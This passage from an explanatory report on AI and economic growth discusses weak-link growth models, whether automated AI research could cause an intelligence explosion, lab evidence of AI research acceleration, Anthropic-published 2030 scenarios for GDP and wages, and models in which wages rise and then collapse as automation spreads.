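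Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects AI to do better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. The blogger thinks software is no longer the main obstacle for robots and the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering. Growth would then reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fast version. The blogger also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show a change that general-purpose AI might already have begun.

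The objection about the data is fair. The forecast for robots is less well supported, since it relies partly on METR's trend in time horizons, which comes from tasks done on a computer. Jones's preferred comparison is the self-driving car, which is still spreading slowly more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a 2005 desert race organized by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Driving is also a single task on which companies have spent heavily.

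Bayesian Investor is right about the model's logic, though. Growth in the model is slow because some tasks need people, and if robots could do all of those tasks, output would grow as fast as machines could build more machines. The blogger concludes that σ would then stop mattering, which goes too far because machines' tasks depend on one another too. An economy of robots would still need copper, electricity and factory space, and whichever of these grew most slowly would become the new weak link. Bayesian Investor does expect energy to limit growth after 2030. Robots would also be scarce at first. Even once one robot could rewire a house, replacing the world's electricians would take millions of robots, and somebody would first have to build the factories to make them.

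## The argument that automated AI research would cause a sudden jump

AI research has few of the physical weak links that hold back the rest of the economy. Researchers read, write code and run experiments on computers, so AI could take over its own development long before it could do physical work such as rewiring a house. Better AI would then do more AI research, which would produce still better AI. This loop is research feedback, which people in the field usually call recursive self-improvement.

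If AI systems did the research to build better AI systems, and each round were quicker than the last, AI could make years' worth of progress in months, while firms were still working out how to use the previous models. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years and that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion could follow.

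The best reason to expect abrupt change is that AI could speed up the research that improves it, and this feedback loop doesn't depend on how fast the rest of the economy adopts AI. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on a number that nobody has measured well, and recent estimates put it close to the point where acceleration stops. Even a sudden jump in AI's abilities would probably not cause a similar jump in GDP.

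### Why returns to research have to exceed one

AI research gets harder over time because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Economists measure this with "returns to research", the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For AI, output is the amount of work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far.

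Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the next doubling of cumulative research effort takes a year. The one after requires twice as much effort, because the total is twice as large. If returns are one, AI has become twice as productive, so that doubling also takes a year. If returns are two, AI is four times as productive and needs only six months. If returns are 0.5, it is only 1.4 times as productive and needs 17 months.

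The table continues the calculation, with the simplification that AI improves only at the end of each doubling.

| Returns to research | Months for 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | AI's productivity after all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | 6 times |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 32 times |
| 1.07 | 12 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 41 times |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1,024 times |

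Progress slows when returns are below one and speeds up when they are above one. In the two rows with returns above one, the intervals shrink steadily enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. That time is two years when returns are 2 and about 21 years when they are 1.07, so although both are explosions in the mathematical sense, only the first would feel like one.

The figure of 1.07 is the central estimate in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The other estimates he collects have central values between about 0.8 and 4. They come from different kinds of software, including computer chess (0.83), image recognition (about 1.2) and language models (1.9).

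### The model by Davidson and colleagues

Davidson and colleagues start from a standard equation for how ideas accumulate. If A is the efficiency of AI, L the amount of research labor and δ a constant, then:

improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most one, and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, L grows only as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does it, L is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by AI's efficiency, A. Substituting C × A for L gives:

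improvement in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth accelerates without limit if the exponent on A is greater than one, which happens when λ is larger than β. In this simple case, returns to research are λ ÷ β, so the condition is again that returns exceed one.

Davidson and colleagues then add other kinds of research, whose results feed into each other. Better AI can help engineers design better chips, which can run more AI. They call this the technological loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

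With the added loops, an explosion may be possible even if progress from software research alone would slow down. Suppose returns in software are 0.8, so each doubling of research raises A by 0.8 doublings. If the same progress also leads to enough new and better chips to raise C by 0.3 doublings, the AI research workforce, C × A, grows by 1.1 doublings, which is more than the next doubling of research requires.

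In one simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Those six years begin only once AI does all software research, which no lab has achieved. The feedback loops outside software are also much slower in practice. A lab can install better software overnight, but a chip factory takes years to build, so an explosion that needed new chips would give more warning.

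### Why AI has to become both cheaper and more capable

The equation above implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, thinks this is implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. AI that writes better code with the same amount of computing power has become more efficient. It becomes more capable only when it can do a task that previously needed a person.

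A hypothetical lab with 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run AI equivalent to another 9,000 shows why both matter. The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to this lab, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between research tasks. Each entry is the number of human researchers who would produce as much as the whole lab.

| | AI can do half the tasks | AI can do 99 percent |
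|---|---|---|
| AI labor equal to 9,000 researchers | 3,600 | 10,000 |
| AI labor equal to 90,000 researchers | 3,960 | 91,000 |

If people still have to do half the tasks, making AI ten times as efficient increases the lab's research output by only a tenth, because those tasks limit the total. Making AI able to do more of the tasks helps until the lab's computing power is spread too thinly across them. The lab gets the large gain only when AI improves in both ways.

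An explosion on fixed computing power therefore requires two kinds of returns to exceed one. Tadepalli puts efficiency returns at about 1.07. He estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading labs has multiplied by about 2.4 each year. The ratio of the logarithms of these rates, which turn repeated multiplication into addition, is 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07.

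Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, which seems comfortably high. He uses METR's time horizons and assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. That assumption is the most doubtful step in his estimate. The 60 percent comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose for testing models. Long tasks are expensive to time, so they are probably rarer in METR's collection than in real research, which would make the remaining work seem to run out faster than it really does.

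Tadepalli's range for this input goes as low as about 30 percent per doubling. Capability returns fall to about 0.8 if we use that value and also lower σ from his 0.61 to 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the economy. Either change alone would leave returns above one.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he considered plausible. Both kinds of returns exceeded one in 49 percent of them. He warns against treating this as a probability, since the data are too noisy and describe past rather than current AI development. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

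### What the labs report about their own progress

A lab whose AI was speeding up research should see its models improve faster. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI now helps the lab's researchers design models, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu also credited it with the faster release schedule but did not claim that the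 process runs on its own.

The two accounts can both be true, because AI might do a great deal of useful research without raising the pace of progress if its help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, but they differed in their trade-off between speed and depth, so the number of releases is weak evidence of how fast the underlying technology improved. The October report is better evidence because it was a formal assessment of this question. An interview with a chief executive in a competitive industry should not outweigh it, though the situation may have changed in the weeks between them.

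The evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. METR assessed the company's research with unusual access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty interval about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

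Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A single doubling of speed is too little evidence for that extrapolation. Progress would also speed up for a while if returns to research were only 0.5, because AI would take over tasks from people and add to the total amount of research. It would slow again once few tasks were left to take over. Researchers could distinguish this temporary speedup from recursive self-improvement only by checking whether progress keeps accelerating while a lab's computing power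 stays fixed, but the leading labs keep buying more.

Measures of activity are even less informative. OpenAI tracks how many lines of code its researchers change and how many experiments they run, but both numbers could double while the number of useful discoveries stayed the same.

The share of the work that still needs people would be more informative. Google found that people remained involved in its research. If people had to do half of all research tasks, the formula behind the lab example would limit the gain from automating the other half to a factor of four.

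A lab could therefore roughly double its pace by having AI do the engineering, even if its staff still came up with most of the ideas. The loop can keep accelerating only if AI takes over coming up with ideas as well.

### Harder ideas, scarce computers and the length of each round

People who doubt an explosion often point out that ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing model size against the amount of data. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but models of an explosion already include them. An explosion requires only that AI's productivity grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery. The objection would be decisive if returns were clearly below one, but current estimates do not show that.

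The scarcity of computing power for experiments is a more serious problem. A researcher with a promising idea has to train a model to test it, and a thousand AI researchers would have to share the same computers. Tadepalli leaves this constraint out of his model but calls it one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

Under the weak-links formula, if experiments account for half the cost of research and σ is 0.5, unlimited free AI researchers would only double a lab's research output. If σ is near 0, they would add almost nothing. Tadepalli reports that estimates of σ between computing power and research labor range from no substitution to easy substitution, so the evidence doesn't settle how large the increase would be.

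The 1.07 may also be too high because Tadepalli divides efficiency progress by the growth in research staff alone. Labs were buying far more computers in those years, and some of the progress must have come from the extra experiments. If labs' total research inputs grew by a factor of 3 a year instead of 2.4, efficiency returns would be 0.84.

Someone who expects an explosion can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ideas, catch bugs before an expensive run, and learn more from small tests. More efficient methods also help, since halving the computing power needed to train a model lets a lab run twice as many experiments of that size. These replies have some force, but they are strongest for small-scale experiments, and some improvements may become apparent only in the largest models.

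Ord raises a separate limit that the standard equations leave out. Each round of the loop takes time, because a lab must train and test a new model before it can do research. He calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when labs can no longer shorten it. Human oversight would lengthen each round, and Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu intends Google to keep that oversight.

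Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to develop, and four successive generations are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as capable as the one before. After two years, AI would be 1,024 times as capable, even though the time between generations had stayed the same. Growth of this kind would never reach infinity, but it could still be too fast for anyone to keep up with.

The models may also be too pessimistic. As Ord notes, most of them describe AI that gets cheaper to run instead of smarter, so they leave out part of what an AI doing research could achieve. Similarly, if an AI chose research directions better than any human, Tadepalli would count that only as a gain in efficiency. This could greatly understate the effect if a few brilliant choices matter more than thousands of routine experiments.

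### Why a jump in AI would not be a jump in GDP

An explosion in AI research would change what AI can do, but GDP would change only as firms and households used the new capabilities, and only as far as the remaining weak links allowed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers, that the wider economy would get a boost if people deployed the new intelligence throughout it.

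Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of AI that can do essentially all work and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), another review, found that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth when AI can replace people in most or all of the economy's tasks, of which AI research is a tiny share.

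Suppose automated AI research makes AI so cheap and capable within a year that all cognitive work becomes free. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, output would rise by up to half before displaced workers moved to other jobs, and firms would probably need years to achieve even that gain. This would be an enormous economic change, but it would raise the level of output once, without permanently raising its growth rate.

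Going further would require machines to do physical work too, and building the robots would take time even with vastly better AI. A sudden jump in capability would most likely come first, with GDP growth picking up over the following years.

In the meantime, official productivity figures could look ordinary while the balance between companies or countries changed completely. Ord points out that research feedback would widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. If returns were 2, as in the last row of the first table, a lab six months behind would have AI a quarter as productive as the leader's after 18 months, and a sixteenth as productive three months later. Whoever controlled the leading system might then have a large say in who received the gains, well before most of them appeared in GDP.

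## The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030

Economists who disagree about AI usually work with different models, so it is hard to tell which assumptions divide them. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) fits the rival views into one model. With one set of inputs, AI matters about as much as the internet did, while with another, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030.

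Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and do not present them as predictions. Their publisher belongs to Anthropic, which benefits if people believe AI will be important. The model shows well which assumptions matter and why the data so far cannot establish whether they are correct. Its extreme scenario is less convincing for 2030, because it requires more new capital than the United States could plausibly build by then.

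### What goes into the model

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only the tasks in these occupations. The other group includes electricians, cooks and drivers. Five inputs describe AI, and two describe how easily people change jobs.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
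|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI's work that it does without a worker | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
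| Effectiveness of a job search in the other group, compared with one's own | 17 percent | 8 percent | 4 percent |
| Share of their extra vacancies that growing occupations advertise each month | 10 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |

Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of all work that involves AI. If AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it 40 percent of the time, that share is 12 percent. It is 4 percent in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. All three scenarios start from an estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 percent of tasks and people use it 10 percent of the time, which makes the share 1.4 percent.

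The values for 2030 are assumptions, though some are based on historical data. From 1987 to 2017, the US economy created about one new task for every two it automated, and the modest scenario uses the same ratio. The 17 percent for job searches comes from records of how often unemployed people switched between the two groups in the 2010s. Korinek and colleagues lower it in the other scenarios because switching should be harder when many people try it at once. Nobody can estimate this effect for AI yet because AI has not displaced enough workers.

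Two of the inputs draw on Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models. An estimate from conversations with Claude implies that AI makes people about five times as productive at the tasks they bring to it. Korinek and colleagues instead start their scenarios from gains of 35 to 57 percent, which are closer to those in field trials.

### The results

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
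|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Labor share | 60 percent | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |
| Average wage compared with no AI | | 0.7 percent higher | 2.1 percent higher | 9.7 percent higher |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | | 0.4 percent higher | 0.3 percent lower | 11.5 percent lower |
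| Wages in other jobs | | 1.1 percent higher | 5.9 percent higher | 33.6 percent higher |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 percent | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 percent | 2.9 percent | 4.5 percent | 17.9 percent |

Even in the substantial scenario, growth would exceed the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, and the labor share would fall almost as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980.

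In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by about a third. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive all the extra income. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31 percent lower, and other workers gain roughly what cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that making up the cognitive workers' loss would cost about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. They note that no country has responded to a new technology with transfers that large.

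### Which inputs make the difference

The first three inputs determine how much more efficient the economy becomes. Korinek and colleagues use nearly the same formula as Acemoglu, and for the substantial scenario it gives:

TFP gain ≈ labor share × tasks affected × use × gain per task = 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent

The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, so it corresponds to the 57 percent gain in the first table. On this scale, each of the three inputs is between 2.5 and 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, which makes their product 20 times as large. The modest scenario's gain is 0.7 percent, close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 percent, although his is spread over ten years.

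This formula does not include the share of work that AI automates. If AI cuts the cost of reviewing a contract by a third, the economy saves the same amount whether a lawyer uses the AI or the AI works alone. But automation and new tasks largely determine who gets the money. The next table shows the model's results for AI with the extreme scenario's reach, use and productivity gain, first with the modest scenario's values for automation and new tasks and then with the extreme ones. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that displaced workers change jobs at once, which is why GDP rises by more than 32 percent in the second row.

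| | GDP | Average wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half automated, one new task for every two automated | 24 percent higher | 17.5 percent higher | 57 percent |
| 90 percent automated, no new tasks | 43 percent higher | 6.5 percent higher | 45 percent |

The economy grows more in the second row because automated work needs more machines, which are added in the model, but average wages rise much less. Whether workers keep receiving the gains therefore depends heavily on two inputs that have little to do with how capable AI is.

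The unemployment predictions also depend on how quickly wages adjust, which is the same in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between cognitive workers' actual wages and the wages that would keep them all employed closes each year, but they acknowledge that economists don't agree on this figure. If wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, cognitive unemployment would be only 2.6 percent, but cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages hardly adjusted, unemployment would reach 24 percent. The prediction of 18 percent unemployment is therefore much more sensitive to the assumed speed of adjustment than the prediction of a large loss to cognitive workers.

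The supply of capital is a bigger problem. In every scenario, more than half of the rise in GDP comes from extra capital. The extreme scenario needs 56 percent more capital by 2030 than there would be without AI. The model's capital stock is about 3.5 times annual GDP, so the country would need roughly $66 trillion of additional buildings, computers and other equipment in three and a half years. This is about half of everything it would produce in that time, and it would be in addition to normal investment.

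Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume capital responds more strongly to higher returns than historical saving would support. They reason that investors around the world can pay for computing equipment, and that firms can build it in a year or two. Rapidly falling hardware prices would also help. Still, 32 percent looks too high even if AI is as capable as the scenario assumes. When they make capital respond only a third as strongly, GDP rises 21 percent and the average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI, because more of the gain goes to the owners of scarce equipment.

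Workers could also do badly with less powerful AI. Korinek and colleagues model a case that takes its values for reach, use and productivity gain from the substantial scenario, and its values for automation, new tasks and job searches from the extreme scenario. They also assume that capital is scarce. In this case, GDP rises 7 percent, but total labor income falls. Keeping cognitive workers' incomes where they would have been without AI would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

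### Why the scenarios look alike until 2027

Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. AI's reach and use follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. These curves give the share of all work that involves AI at each date.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.4 percent |
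| Start of 2027 | 1.6 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2 percent | 3.9 percent | 7.4 percent |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 17 percent |
| Start of 2030 | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |

At the start of 2027, AI has raised TFP by about 0.3 percent in the modest scenario and 0.8 percent in the extreme one. A difference of half a percent that builds up over several years could easily fail to show up in official statistics. A year later the figures are 0.4 and 2.7 percent, a difference that would be much harder to miss.

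The scenarios diverge late partly because Korinek and colleagues make every path pass through the same point in mid-2026. Even with different curves, AI's small effects on productivity and jobs so far would fit both a future where little changes and the first years of an economic transformation. Korinek and colleagues conclude that today's data cannot rule out any of the three scenarios. In July, when he helped organize a statement on AI by more than 200 economists, Korinek had similarly said, "We are driving in the fog" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026).

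Korinek and his coauthor Peter McCrory think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, though Axios adds that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs. Data on AI use should indicate this earlier than GDP does. In the extreme scenario, the share of work involving AI nearly doubles in the second half of 2026 and then almost triples in 2027.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, reports that the share of businesses paying for AI, as measured by the payments company Ramp, rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 percent. This is only weak evidence against the extreme path, because firms that already pay for AI could be using it for far more of their work.

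The starting point is uncertain too. Korinek and colleagues noted that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but they set the extent of use at 10 percent because firms that adopt AI use it for only some of their work. Their resulting figure for mid-2026, 1.4 percent of all work, is near the bottom of another study's range for late 2024, which was 1.3 to 5.4 percent of work hours. If the true figure is already higher, the modest scenario may be too low. Some economists who commented on a draft thought so, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an online tool that lets readers try their own inputs.

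### Why research adds so little

AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas in this model, but the effect by 2030 is tiny. Research receives a set share of GDP, so when AI makes GDP 32 percent larger, the research budget also grows by 32 percent. But ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, and a bigger budget takes time to pay off. In the extreme scenario, the annual growth rate of the stock of ideas that make workers more productive rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been. If the research budget stayed 32 percent higher, the stock would be about 10 percent larger after several decades.

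This result doesn't show whether automated AI research could cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In the model, new ideas make people more productive but never make AI better or let it take over another task. Korinek and colleagues set AI's progress by hand, and they describe any gains from research feedback as already "hard-coded" into the productivity gain per task. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, so in that scenario Korinek and colleagues assume the consequences of research feedback without explaining how it would happen.

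Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound because their model leaves out loops that could make growth explosive. Those loops do so in Korinek's work with Davidson. More than one reviewer also thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. McCrory accepts that standard models allow something like a singularity if AI automates innovation, but Fortune (2026) reports that he does not expect it as soon as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does.

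### What Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to compare the scenarios with public opinion. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new kind of job.

Opinions varied widely. Fifty-two percent of respondents expected that by 2030 AI would be able to run a small online business profitably with no employees. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, while 40 percent said it never would. About 30 percent thought AI saved no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent thought it cut the time at least in half.

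Korinek and colleagues then ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030 and unemployment of 4.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. About a tenth of respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario.

The respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment, so the close match depends on how Korinek and colleagues converted their answers. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, which Korinek and colleagues counted as 71 percent of all cognitive work. But when people in cognitive jobs were asked about their own work, the median answer was that AI would be able to do tasks taking up 27 percent of their hours. Using that figure would cut the estimated TFP gain by more than half. People may underestimate how exposed their own jobs are, but they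 know those jobs better than they know fields such as contract law or bookkeeping.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not include catastrophe. Axios notes that, the night before its report on the scenarios, three Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence. Nolan reports that they put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Gizmodo mocked the company for leaving that outcome out. Korinek and colleagues state the omission plainly, and a model of wages and vacancies cannot estimate such a risk. But the omission matters most in the extreme scenario, which has the largest gains, because that scenario probably requires self-improving AI.

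The model also assumes that somebody buys everything the economy can produce. But laid-off office workers would cut their spending, and restaurants and builders might then lay people off as well. This makes the 34 percent rise in other workers' wages especially doubtful, because the extra demand for their work would have to come largely from the spending and investment of capital owners, whose income rises 81 percent.

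Ben Moll, who commented on a draft of the paper, doubts that growth will explode, and demand is one of his reasons. Nolan lists five conditions that he thinks would all have to hold for growth to explode. People would have to keep spending on whatever AI made cheap, and total demand would have to absorb the new output. AI would have to spread far faster than earlier technologies and automate its own research. There would also have to be no major cyber incident that destroyed trust and investment.

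Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, so AI cannot do physical work in their scenarios. This omission is the main reason they stop at 2030, and it means the model cannot show whether 15 percent growth would last. If the extreme scenario's curves continued, AI would take on another 13 percent of all work in 2029, 12 percent in 2030, 9 percent in 2031 and 5 percent in 2032, as it ran out of cognitive tasks. Growth would eventually slow unless machines began doing physical work, in which case they would compete with the electricians and drivers whose wages had risen most.

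## Korinek and Suh's model of wages that rise and then collapse

Once machines can do both office work and physical work, people can no longer protect their pay by changing occupation. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) examines how wages might change as that point approaches. In the model, automation raises wages for a long time and then lowers them, and the steepest fall can come while some tasks still need people. Output keeps growing, but workers stop receiving most of the gains.

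The model gives good reason not to treat rising wages as evidence that wages will keep rising. It is less useful for predicting how far wages would fall, because that depends on how much machinery it takes to replace a person, which nobody has measured.

### Why wages rise before they fall

Korinek and Suh use a task model with weak links, much like Jones and Tonetti's. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. This ranking often differs from how hard people find the tasks, in line with Moravec's paradox. People can do all tasks, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as computing improves. For simplicity, the model assumes that one unit of capital does as much as one unit of labor on any task machines can do.

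When machines become able to do another task, firms can spread their capital over more of the economy's work. Output rises, and firms will pay more for the human tasks that still limit it. But displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and this crowding lowers the value of each worker's labor. The rise in output affects wages more at first, but crowding eventually outweighs it because each newly automated task pushes workers into an ever smaller set.

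Take an economy with one unit of labor, ten units of capital (K) and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. If machines can do a fraction f of the tasks, Korinek and Suh's equations reduce to:

output = 1 ÷ (f² ÷ K + (1 − f)²)

wage = output² × (1 − f)²

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91 percent |
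| 70 percent | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65 percent |
| 80 percent | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38 percent |
| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11 percent |
| 91 percent or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 percent |

In the model, wages peak when machines can do 70 percent of the tasks. As that share rises from 70 to 90 percent, output grows by half and wages fall by three quarters.

When machines can do 91 percent of tasks, each human task has as much labor available as each machine task has capital, so an extra worker is worth as much as an extra machine. The other 9 percent of tasks still need people, but this no longer supports wages because more than enough people are available to do them. A weak link can therefore hold back output for decades without protecting the pay of the people who work on it. A lower σ delays the fall in wages and makes it steeper. With σ at 0.2, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks,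 then drop by about 85 percent before the share reaches 91 percent.

### The race between automation and capital

The example keeps capital fixed, but automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it. More machines make human labor scarce again and push wages back up. If the automated share in the example rises from 80 to 90 percent, capital has to grow from 10 units to about 19 to keep the wage at 3.7. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

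Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, so that some tasks are always left. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these long-run results:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 percent | 10 percent |
| 9 percent | 18 percent |
| 14 percent | 8 percent |
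| More than 18 percent | None, after a collapse |

The large numbers depend on their assumption that a fully automated economy can grow 18 percent a year. Still, Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the past American pace of automation, about 1.7 percent, is far below the range where faster automation hurts wages. Workers' experience since 1950 is therefore a poor guide to what much faster automation would do to them.

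If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the finite power of the brain suggests, machines will eventually be able to do all of them, and wages will collapse however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh simulated this with full automation after 20 years and after 5, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the 20-year case, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. In the 5-year case, they collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that the wage falls by almost two thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5.

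A collapse may not be permanent. In another simulation, machines quickly take over a large block of tasks but leave a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up to make labor scarce again.

Korinek and Suh also test two additions to the model that have opposite effects on wages. If a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even at the historical pace of automation. If machines also do research, technology improves so fast that wages can take off again after a collapse. The model does not combine the two additions, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

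### What a worker would be worth after AGI

Korinek has since been more cautious about the collapse. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026), Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust but write that the later fall depends on how the transition unfolds. Korinek and Suh chose their starting values to match today's labor share, which depends on both how many tasks machines already do and how productive a person is compared with a machine. Nobody observes either directly, and different combinations fit today's data equally well but give different wages after full automation.

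Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investment catches up. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those whose jobs the newcomers do best may lose. The comparison fails when capital that would have equipped people goes to robots instead. A construction company that can buy a second robot crew may stop buying better cranes for its human crew, which then becomes less productive.

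In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo instead assumes that AGI exists and that computing power keeps growing, and asks what people would then earn. No firm would pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could do the same work. Wages therefore have a ceiling, but they stay above zero because computing is never free.

The labor share, however, falls toward zero. Suppose the whole workforce can do the same amount of work as 100 units of computing. When the economy has 100 units of computing, labor receives half of all income. With 900 units it receives 10 percent, and with 9,900 it receives 1 percent. Nobody's wage has to fall for this to happen, because the rest of the economy grows faster than human work does.

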